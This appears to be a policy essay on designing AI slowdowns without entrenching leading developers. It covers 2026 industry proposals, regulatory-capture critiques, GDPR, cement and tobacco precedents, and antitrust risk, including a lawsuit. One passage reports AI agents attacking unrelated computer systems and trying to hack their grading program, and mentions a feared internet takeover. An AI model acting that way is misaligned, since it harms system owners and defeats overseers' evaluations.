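# Designing AI slowdowns that do not entrench today's leading developers

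## What an AI slowdown is and why it might protect today's leaders

An AI slowdown is any rule or agreement that delays the arrival of the most capable AI systems. A government can impose one by law, and companies can agree on one among themselves. The extreme case is a pause, which stops development of these systems entirely, but most current proposals fall well short of that.

A slowdown would mainly restrict frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of the time, or ones close to them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics point out that these companies are already ahead, and that a rule that slows everyone may also stop others from catching up. How much a slowdown protects the leaders in this way depends on who imposes it, what it limits, whom it covers and when it ends.

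Frontier developers use computing power, or "compute", in three ways. They train new models and run the research experiments that lead up to a training run. They do safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or studying why it misbehaves. They also run finished models to answer customers' requests. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

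Much of the hardware can do all of these jobs, so a limit on training frees chips for the others. A company barred from training a larger model can use its chips for safety work, as supporters of a slowdown hope, or to serve more customers and earn more. A newcomer without customers has no such income.

### Why slow down, and what happened in 2026

The case for a slowdown rests on the worry that safety work may not keep up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), dated the acceleration of this process to roughly this summer. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with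 the same faults could take over the internet. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would let researchers reduce the risk greatly, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to display the faults that researchers need to study. The argument depends heavily on this forecast about research that nobody has done yet.

The first move of the year came on 28 July, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the tools ready for later use and did not call for an immediate change of pace, as thezvi stressed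 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The US government had just shown that it could hold models back. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6.

Amodei published his essay on the morning of 12 September. Within nine hours the heads of three rival laboratories had backed him, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct while leaving the details open. Amodei's plan has three steps:

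- outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, a step to which Anthropic committed itself at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, for which they would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult;
- democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

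On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and use. Second, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor assesses the monitoring again. Fourth, a committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

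The accord is voluntary and contains no limit on speed, so it is not a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord also matters for competition because the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and none of them is a small developer.

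The proposals of 30 November go further. Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but called for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next. On the same day, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next limit. Either plan would delay models that companies could otherwise build.

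### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its own advantage. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has repeatedly accused leading AI developers of seeking it. In August, Fortune (2026) reported his argument that Anthropic uses fear of AI's risks to win stringent regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with, eliminating competition from start-ups and open-source models. On 12 September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. If they waited for the government, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He also told them to stop seeking relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted them to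 drop their request for an approval process that would displace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. He also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

The obvious objection to the dare is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories as caught in this position. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is a little more hopeful. It models two profit-seeking firms that each choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual racing breaks down and restraint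 can hold without any government involvement. In between, either outcome is possible. So Sacks could be right that no law is necessary, but on this model his case is strongest when the danger is severe, which is also when a failed voluntary effort would do the most harm.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a similar charge from a different political direction. He writes that Amodei's plan amounts to "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", since the government would require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere. Unlike Sacks, who wants no approval regime, Karpf wants the state to do more, and he points to the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

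Fudenberg and Koh cite two more critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their rents, the profits they earn beyond what competition would allow. They cite Doctorow's 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Horowitz is concerned above all with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and considers them critical for security, innovation and competition. The July interview *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) covers the push to restrict these models and the prospect of a handful of laboratories dominating the field. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and government-relations staff needed for a complicated certification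 process, while start-ups do not.

Almost everyone in this argument has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay, and Horowitz's firm makes its money by investing in technology companies. But people's positions do not always match their interests. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic who praises its performance, warns that the regulation the company favours could produce an oligopoly, even though such rules would raise the value of his own stake if he is right.

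A rule has the same consequences whoever proposed it and whatever their motive. Even a sincere company can propose a rule that ruins competition, which is roughly how Karpf reads Amodei, and a greedy company's proposal can leave competition intact. Motive is still a good reason to read the details with suspicion, because a company that helps draft a rule knows which details favour it.

### Entrenchment and two kinds of neutrality

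An incumbent is a frontier developer that leads when the slowdown begins, and an entrant is a new or trailing developer trying to reach the frontier. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that incumbents gain from the slowdown rule rather than from better products. A company that stays ahead because customers prefer its models is not entrenched, however large its market share.

A rule is neutral in form if the same text applies to every developer. It is neutral in effect if it does not widen or prolong the incumbents' lead compared with having no rule.

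Suppose a leader has just released a new model, its nearest rival is three months behind, and a law then forbids everyone to train frontier models for twelve months. The law applies equally to every developer, but it makes customers wait fifteen months instead of three for a second supplier of an equally capable model. Throughout the freeze, the leader sells the best model on the market and no one may train a better one.

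Whether the rival ends up worse off than with no rule is less clear, because the leader would also have advanced during those months. Fudenberg and Koh did not study a compulsory freeze, but the answer within their game follows from their profit formula. In the game, a firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A leader whose capability is G higher than the follower's therefore earns e^((α+β)G) times as much, and a freeze on both firms holds that ratio constant.

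If both firms would otherwise have raced at full speed, the gap would have stayed at G anyway, so the freeze does not affect it. If they would instead have paced themselves, the follower would have developed at full speed while the leader, once far enough beyond the safety threshold, stopped and waited for either safety research or the follower to catch up. The gap would have shrunk during that wait, and an identical freeze on both firms prevents this. In the game, then, the freeze entrenches the leader only if the follower would otherwise have been closing the gap.

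Real markets are probably harsher on the follower than the game is, because a real incumbent can save a year's income from customers and spend it on chips for when the freeze ends. Firms in the game cannot do this, since their profit depends only on present capability.

A rule could instead hold back only the leader. It would not treat all developers alike, but it would let others catch up, and people disagree about whether that is safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger depends only on the most capable model in existence, so a second firm at the same level adds no danger. People who see every extra developer near the frontier as another possible source of accidents, or another reason to hurry, will reject that assumption. Amodei argues that a careful company does more to move its rivals towards safer practices when it is ahead, though he concedes that its lead also accelerates the field.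 On that view some leads are worth protecting, which again raises Karpf's question of who gets to decide.

### Why the size of the gap matters

How much a freeze protects the leader depends on how far behind the challengers are and whether they are catching up. Outsiders can judge this only roughly, because frontier developers run models internally before releasing them.

Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their game. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder restraint is to sustain, because a firm that abandons it gains a lead before its rival can respond. An embedded evaluator who reports on internal work would shorten the delay, and could also help a regulator tell whether a follower was catching up when a freeze began.

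The follower in the earlier example is three months behind, so a 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's range, is about as long as its lag. If the wait bound only the leader, the follower could roughly match the leader's current model before the wait ended. If it bound both equally, the order would probably stay the same.

An American law might not bind foreign developers that trail US companies. Amodei wrote in September, as Berkowitz reported, that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because beyond that point the projects that have not slowed down pull ahead. A freeze in democratic countries alone that outlasted this lead would protect American incumbents from American entrants but let Chinese developers overtake them.

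## How safety rules have raised barriers to new companies

A rule can protect the leading companies without halting anyone's work if it makes entering a market harder than staying in it. Economists have looked for this effect in web technology, cement and cigarettes, after governments tightened the rules on privacy, air pollution and smoking. There is real evidence that the rules harmed entrants, but it is patchy. In each case the harm came from particular details of the rule, which an AI slowdown might or might not share.

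### How a rule comes to favour established companies

Safety rules raise barriers most simply through compliance costs that don't vary with company size. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to spend the same $20 million a year on testing, audits and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

Compliance costs can be compared with a company's spending as well as its revenue. A start-up trying to reach the frontier is funded mainly by investors and spends much of that money on computing power. If it buys $1 billion of compute a year, a $20 million compliance bill adds 2% to that expense, which probably won't decide whether it enters the market.

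Fixed costs do more harm to small developers far from the frontier, and a law can exempt those developers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, but some other duties apply only to large ones. If the $20 million duty in the example applied only above $500 million in revenue, it would cost a developer at most 4% of its revenue.

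The $20 million is an assumption, because there seems to be no reliable public estimate of what a frontier safety law costs. Claims that safety rules are cheap or ruinous are therefore mostly guesses. The closest estimate, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, covers California's privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. It calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and ends up asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours.

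Lawmakers also often apply looser rules to what already exists, a practice known as grandfathering. An AI law might require a new safety test for every future model but exempt the models already on sale, nearly all of which belong to incumbents. Such exemptions are politically convenient because only companies that already exist can complain. Governments create the same bias when they hand out permits based on past activity.

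Another barrier is the sunk cost of entry, the money a company must spend before it can sell anything and cannot get back if it fails. Incumbents have already paid this cost, but a newcomer must expect enough profit to cover it. When it rises, fewer companies try to enter, and incumbents face less pressure to keep prices down.

A rule can raise incumbents' profits by making the whole industry produce less. If every company cuts output at once, prices go up. Antitrust law forbids companies to arrange this among themselves, as a cartel would. A rule can also reduce what companies spend competing with one another. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, give the example of advertising, where each company spends heavily just to offset the others, so all of them would gain from a joint limit. Frontier developers could be in a similar position with training runs.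 If they train larger models partly to keep up with one another, a slowdown saves all of them money, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

Finally, the companies that exist when the government writes a rule can influence it. Hassabis proposed an industry-run regulator for AI this summer, modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. But large companies do not always want the same rule. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

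### The GDPR and the choice of suppliers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The maximum fine is therefore 4% of annual revenue for a company with €2 billion in revenue, but twice annual revenue for a company with €10 million.

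Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors handle visitors' data. Throughout 2018, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, browsed more than 27,000 leading websites as if from France and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Three quarters of that fall came within two days of the deadline, which makes an unrelated cause unlikely.

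The websites mostly kept the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, which largely benefited Google and Facebook. In advertising, concentration rose by 25.3%. Whether a site asked its visitors for consent made no difference, which suggests that the websites, not their visitors, were choosing the large vendors.

By the end of 2018 the overall rise in concentration had disappeared, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. This reversal is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the GDPR. Enforcement was also weak, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. The early effect may have faded because the market adjusted, or because websites noticed that they weren't being punished. A slowdown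 with evaluators inside the companies would be harder to ignore, so any similar rise in concentration might last longer.

The harm probably arose because websites took on legal risk when they chose a vendor, and a large vendor seemed safer. An AI law would create the same incentive if it made hospitals or banks answerable for faults in the models they buy, because a cautious bank would prefer a developer with a large legal department. The November slowdown plans avoid most of this problem by putting the main duties on developers.

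A second GDPR study is better known and more disputed. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that new entries fell by 47.2%.

They explain this by comparing costs with expected revenue. Before the law, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of developing it. The GDPR raises that cost and lowers revenue, so some apps are no longer worth launching. The owner of an existing app already knows what it earns and only has to pay to bring it into compliance, which costs less than building a new one. Owners therefore withdraw only the apps that almost nobody uses, while developers give up on new apps that might have become popular.

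The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps included good ones as well as bad ones. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was clearing old apps out of its store at the time. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and more than 116,000 disappeared on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost far less than a third of its apps. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law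 had caused so many apps to disappear.

These objections seriously weaken the finding about exit. They weaken the finding about entry less, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. Something else in 2018 could have discouraged app developers everywhere, and this is hard to rule out because the GDPR covers anyone with European users, leaving few unaffected apps for comparison. The law probably did reduce entry, but nobody knows well by how much.

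The GDPR raised barriers to new companies because it applied so broadly. It gave a hobbyist with one app many of the same tasks as a large company, such as appointing a data protection officer and taking legal advice. A slowdown that covered only frontier developers would not affect such hobbyists, but it would become similarly broad if its threshold stayed fixed while ordinary models grew past it.

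### Cement and the cost of getting started

In 1990 the United States amended its Clean Air Act, imposing stricter rules on cement makers. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, argued that the usual cost estimates, which rely on engineers' figures for new equipment, ignore how such rules change the number of competitors. He modelled how companies decide over time whether to enter the industry and how much to invest, and used their behaviour to estimate costs that outsiders cannot observe.

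The amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entry. Ryan estimated that this reduced surplus, the combined benefit to buyers and sellers from the market, by between $810 million and $3.2 billion. The engineers' method leaves out the harm to consumers. It also counts existing companies as losers because they pay for compliance, when they actually gain because fewer competitors enter the market.

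The range is wide, and the entry costs come from a model rather than from companies' accounts. Still, this case is the closest of those here to what critics of a slowdown fear, because the incumbents could benefit without making better cement.

An AI slowdown would share this feature if developers had to meet an expensive requirement before their first sale. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million a month and must wait 90 days for approval to release its first model. It spends $150 million during the wait with no revenue, while an incumbent waiting for approval of its next model keeps selling its last one. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would burden newcomers less because, as he described it, developers would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one, but not before selling it.

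A cement plant runs for decades, so a company that built one before the rule can avoid the new entry cost for a very long time. AI models are out of date within months. This helps entrants if each new model needs approval, because incumbents then have to pay repeatedly too, and the newcomer's disadvantage is mostly that it has no income to pay with. If instead a company needs a licence only once, and existing developers receive theirs automatically, incumbents would avoid the entry cost for much longer, as they do in cement.

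### The tobacco settlement and the companies outside it

In November 1998 the four dominant American cigarette makers settled lawsuits in which states sought to recover the cost of treating smokers. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies promised 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their marketing.

The 1998 tobacco settlement divided the annual payment according to each company's current share of sales, whereas an ordinary settlement would have charged each company for harm it had already done. Viscusi and Hersch point out that the payment therefore worked like a tax of roughly 33 cents a packet, and that smokers paid most of it through higher prices. A newcomer that owed nothing could use that advantage to undercut the companies on every packet, which it could not have done if they had owed a fixed sum for the past.

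The agreement gave the states a reason to remove this threat. If companies outside the agreement took more than two percentage points of the market from those inside, the payments to the states would shrink by three times the excess. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute* (1999), a loss of 5% of the market cuts the payments by 9%, and a loss of 12% cuts them by 30%.

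A state could escape the cut by passing and enforcing an escrow law. Such a law makes a company outside the agreement either join and pay under it or put a similar amount into a locked account, where the money stays for 25 years unless the state wins a case against the company. Every settling state passed one. North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, told a committee of the North Dakota Legislature in 1999 that without the law, payments to the state could fall to zero.

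The rules also favoured companies that were in the market early. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described the terms in *Freedom Holdings Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010), a challenge brought by two cigarette importers. A small manufacturer that joined the tobacco settlement within 60 days paid nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share, or 125% of its 1997 share if that was higher, while a company founded in 2000 paid on every cigarette it sold.

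For a few years, newcomers found a way around these requirements. The first escrow laws let a company take back any deposit above the state's share of the national settlement. New York's share was 12.76%, so a company that sold only in New York could recover 87.24% of its deposit, while one that sold the same amount across the country recovered nothing. Starting in 2003, New York and other states ended these refunds.

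In September of that year William Sorrell, who chaired the National Association of Attorneys General, wrote in a memo that "All states have an interest in reducing NPM sales in every state". NPMs were companies outside the agreement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Big Tobacco Market Share Is Big Concern for States*, which quotes the memo, asks whether that sounds like a public official or a business partner. The National Association of Attorneys General defended the escrow laws on health grounds, arguing that they preserved the gains of the settlement and ensured that money would be available if a state later won a judgment. The Second Circuit ruled against importers who had argued that New York's laws violated antitrust law and the constitution.

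The big cigarette companies do not appear to have tightened their hold on the market, despite so much protection. Viscusi and Hersch measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. The cigarette market scored 3,327 in 1998 and 3,336 in 2005, even though two of the four large companies merged in between. Philip Morris, the leader, had 49% of sales in both years. Small manufacturers took 8% of the market between 1997 and 2003, according to a consultants' report described in the West Virginia Record's *Little tobacco companies growth could trigger settlement reduction*.

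The small companies' growth doesn't show that the escrow laws were harmless, because the laws were not fully effective at the time. Part of the growth came from refunds that the states later abolished, and the states also blamed companies that were not paying into escrow at all.

Profits can also rise without showing up in market shares. In *Public Policy and Market Competition* (2010), Ciliberto and Kuminoff estimated how smokers respond to prices, then compared prices after the settlement with those that different kinds of competition would produce. They could not rule out collusion among the companies, but they did not show that it occurred, and their result depends on assumptions such as perfect foresight by the companies.

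Two features of the settlement hindered new companies most. Viscusi and Hersch note that the negotiators included the major producers but no potential newcomers. The states also lost money when companies outside the settlement grew. The White House accord of September resembles the settlement in who negotiated it, but it imposes nothing on companies that did not sign. A closer match would be a deal in which the leading developers accepted a slowdown in return for protection from lawsuits, and the government imposed the same terms on everyone who came later. Sacks warned of roughly this trade when he complained about replacing product liability with an approval process. The second feature is easy to avoid, because a slowdown does not require the government's income to depend on who leads the market.

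The case for applying rules to newcomers is stronger for AI than it was for cigarettes. The cigarette settlement was supposed to compensate for past wrongs, which a new company had not committed. An AI slowdown addresses the danger of future models, and a newcomer's model could be as dangerous as anyone else's.

### Rules that left entry alone or encouraged it

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt companies to invent cleaner technologies. These findings are compatible with Ryan's cement study because research on competitiveness mostly examines whether regulated companies lose business to rivals under looser rules, for instance abroad. A rule can leave those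 companies competitive and still keep newcomers out, as it did in cement.

A rule can also create a new market. Johnson and colleagues found that the use of privacy-related vendors more than doubled in 2018, while other vendors lost customers. AI safety rules could do the same for testing and auditing companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. This requirement benefits auditors but does not add competitors at the frontier.

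A rule is more promising for entrants when the incumbents' own technology struggles to meet it. Environmental standards helped Tesla and BYD, the American and Chinese electric carmakers, although Abiri's claim that the standards created them is too strong, since both companies also had government subsidies. Tesla earned money by selling emission credits to carmakers that fell short of the standards. An AI law could give newcomers a similar opening if it required a level of safety but let developers choose how to reach it, because a start-up that could do so more cheaply would gain on the leaders.

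CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state AI bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Leading developers already do most of what such a law requires, so it adds little work for them. A newcomer has to build the same procedures from scratch once it is large enough for the law to apply.

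## Company agreement, statute or case-by-case control

Which companies a slowdown covers depends largely on who imposes it. An agreement among rival developers binds only those that sign. A statute binds every developer that meets its definition, including companies founded later. Officials who decide model by model can hold back a single company and leave its competitors alone.

Amodei's September plan relied heavily on agreement among companies. Companies can agree much faster than a legislature can pass a law. A newcomer outside the agreement may continue at full speed and catch up, which would limit entrenchment but could weaken the slowdown. But in the United States, an agreement among competitors to slow down may well be illegal.

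### Why an agreed pause may break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust law, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they hear no justification and the plaintiff mainly has to prove that the agreement existed.

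Courts treat most agreements to restrict output, which are typical of cartels, as illegal per se. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is such an agreement in form, because direct competitors promise one another to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements outright.

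The Court considered the justifications in that case, which concerned a limit on televised college football games. It applied the rule of reason because football teams cannot hold a season without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the limit. AI developers would struggle to have their justifications considered on the same grounds, since a company can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

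Much depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they meet defined safety thresholds.

Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to stop, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A contract to stop together carries a high risk of per se treatment. Felstead finds an intermediate version easier to defend, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Even under this arrangement, one company's failed test holds back another company's product.

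A pause among companies holds only if they commit to it, check on one another and punish cheats, and each of those steps is evidence of an agreement. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model is legally safer, because each firm watches its rival and holds back while that is in its interest. Antitrust law does not forbid competitors to behave alike without an agreement. But this restraint breaks down in some conditions, which is why people want a binding agreement.

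### Whether safety is a defence

Developers could defend an agreed pause by arguing that its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, not to raise prices. The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price for a job. The society argued that engineers who had to underbid one another would cut corners and produce structures that endangered the public.

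The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so nobody may defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It therefore did not need to decide whether the society was right, and called its argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under this ruling, people who think an industry is too dangerous for ordinary competition have to persuade Congress.

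Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason seems weak, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the harm is a better distinction, but the Court's reasoning does not obviously allow for it.

Developers would probably do better to argue that a particular agreement improves competition. Customers want to know whether a model will attack their computers, so a shared test for this helps them choose between products. That argument works for joint testing where each company then decides for itself whether to release its model. It is much harder to make for an agreement to stop development.

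A company might also regret the agreement even if it won in court. Private plaintiffs can claim treble damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. If a court found that an agreed slowdown had cost each of 50 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the companies would owe $3.6 billion. Few general counsels would recommend risking that on an untested defence.

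### The request for an exemption

Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, when he wrote that the government should mediate between the companies or at least enable their discussions, and that it would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Taken literally, Amodei's waiver would not have been enough for his own plan, which included limits on the rate of progress, because it would have allowed companies to talk about safety but not to restrict output.

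Earlier in the year, senators had secured a similar, narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By September the mood was hostile, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for companies this powerful.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded on 15 September. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off all his alarm bells. He thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

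Ferguson is right to worry about combining an exemption with regulation. An exemption alone would let the leaders slow down together, but outsiders could then overtake them, which limits how long the leaders could profit from it. Regulation alone could make entry harder, but the leaders would still have to compete with one another. With both, the leaders could slow down together while regulation made it harder for outsiders to overtake them. His argument is much weaker against an exemption that puts no new burden on entrants.

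The administration's position is unclear. It dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", investors' slang for building lasting protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 said the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. President Trump asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". These two objections can hardly apply to the same rule, though a light rule might protect the leaders and a severe one might ruin them.

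Critics outside the administration have been just as harsh. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that the industry is asking for immunity from the rules on collusion, a regulator of its own, and federal law that overrides state law, all of which would free it from existing law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose instead a structure for safety talks that would serve until Washington has better leadership.

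Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation but not much keener on an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether companies that agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Most rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. A couple thought existing law was enough by itself, and one was open to an exemption.

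The panel also disagreed about what courts may weigh. One member thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that this would invite agencies and judges to excuse harm to competition because of some unrelated benefit, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. That member also thought they would soon do the same for social goals other than safety. If the second member is right, agency guidance can make joint testing legally safer but can do little for a joint pause. One panelist who opposed an exemption wanted the government to regulate AI directly instead.

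### Buist v. Anthropic

The legal risk became concrete on 18 September, when four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the four companies breached section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow down improvements to competing products. They want treble damages and an injunction, and hope to represent subscribers nationwide.

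The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver against the companies, arguing that they asked for permission because they knew they needed it. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege private contacts as well. They say that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

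Prices have not gone up, so the plaintiffs must show another kind of injury. They argue that a subscription buys future improvements as well as today's model, so a customer who pays the same fee for slower improvement is being overcharged. They concede that no effect on products has appeared yet, as Levine notes, but say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

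The case seems weakest on whether there was an agreement. Several executives have said publicly that progress should be slower, but that doesn't mean they promised one another to slow down. The most definite commitment the complaint attributes to Altman is to the first step of Amodei's plan, which puts outside evaluators inside companies and doesn't limit anyone's output. The alleged working group and Lehane's remark help the plaintiffs more, but companies can work together on testing for months without discussing the pace of development.

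Levine reported that by 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. Responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. It had not certified a class or ruled on any of the allegations.

The plaintiffs object to companies privately agreeing to slow down. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Even a weak case of this kind may discourage companies from signing any agreement, since the plaintiffs sued within a week of Amodei's essay.

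### Narrower routes to cooperation

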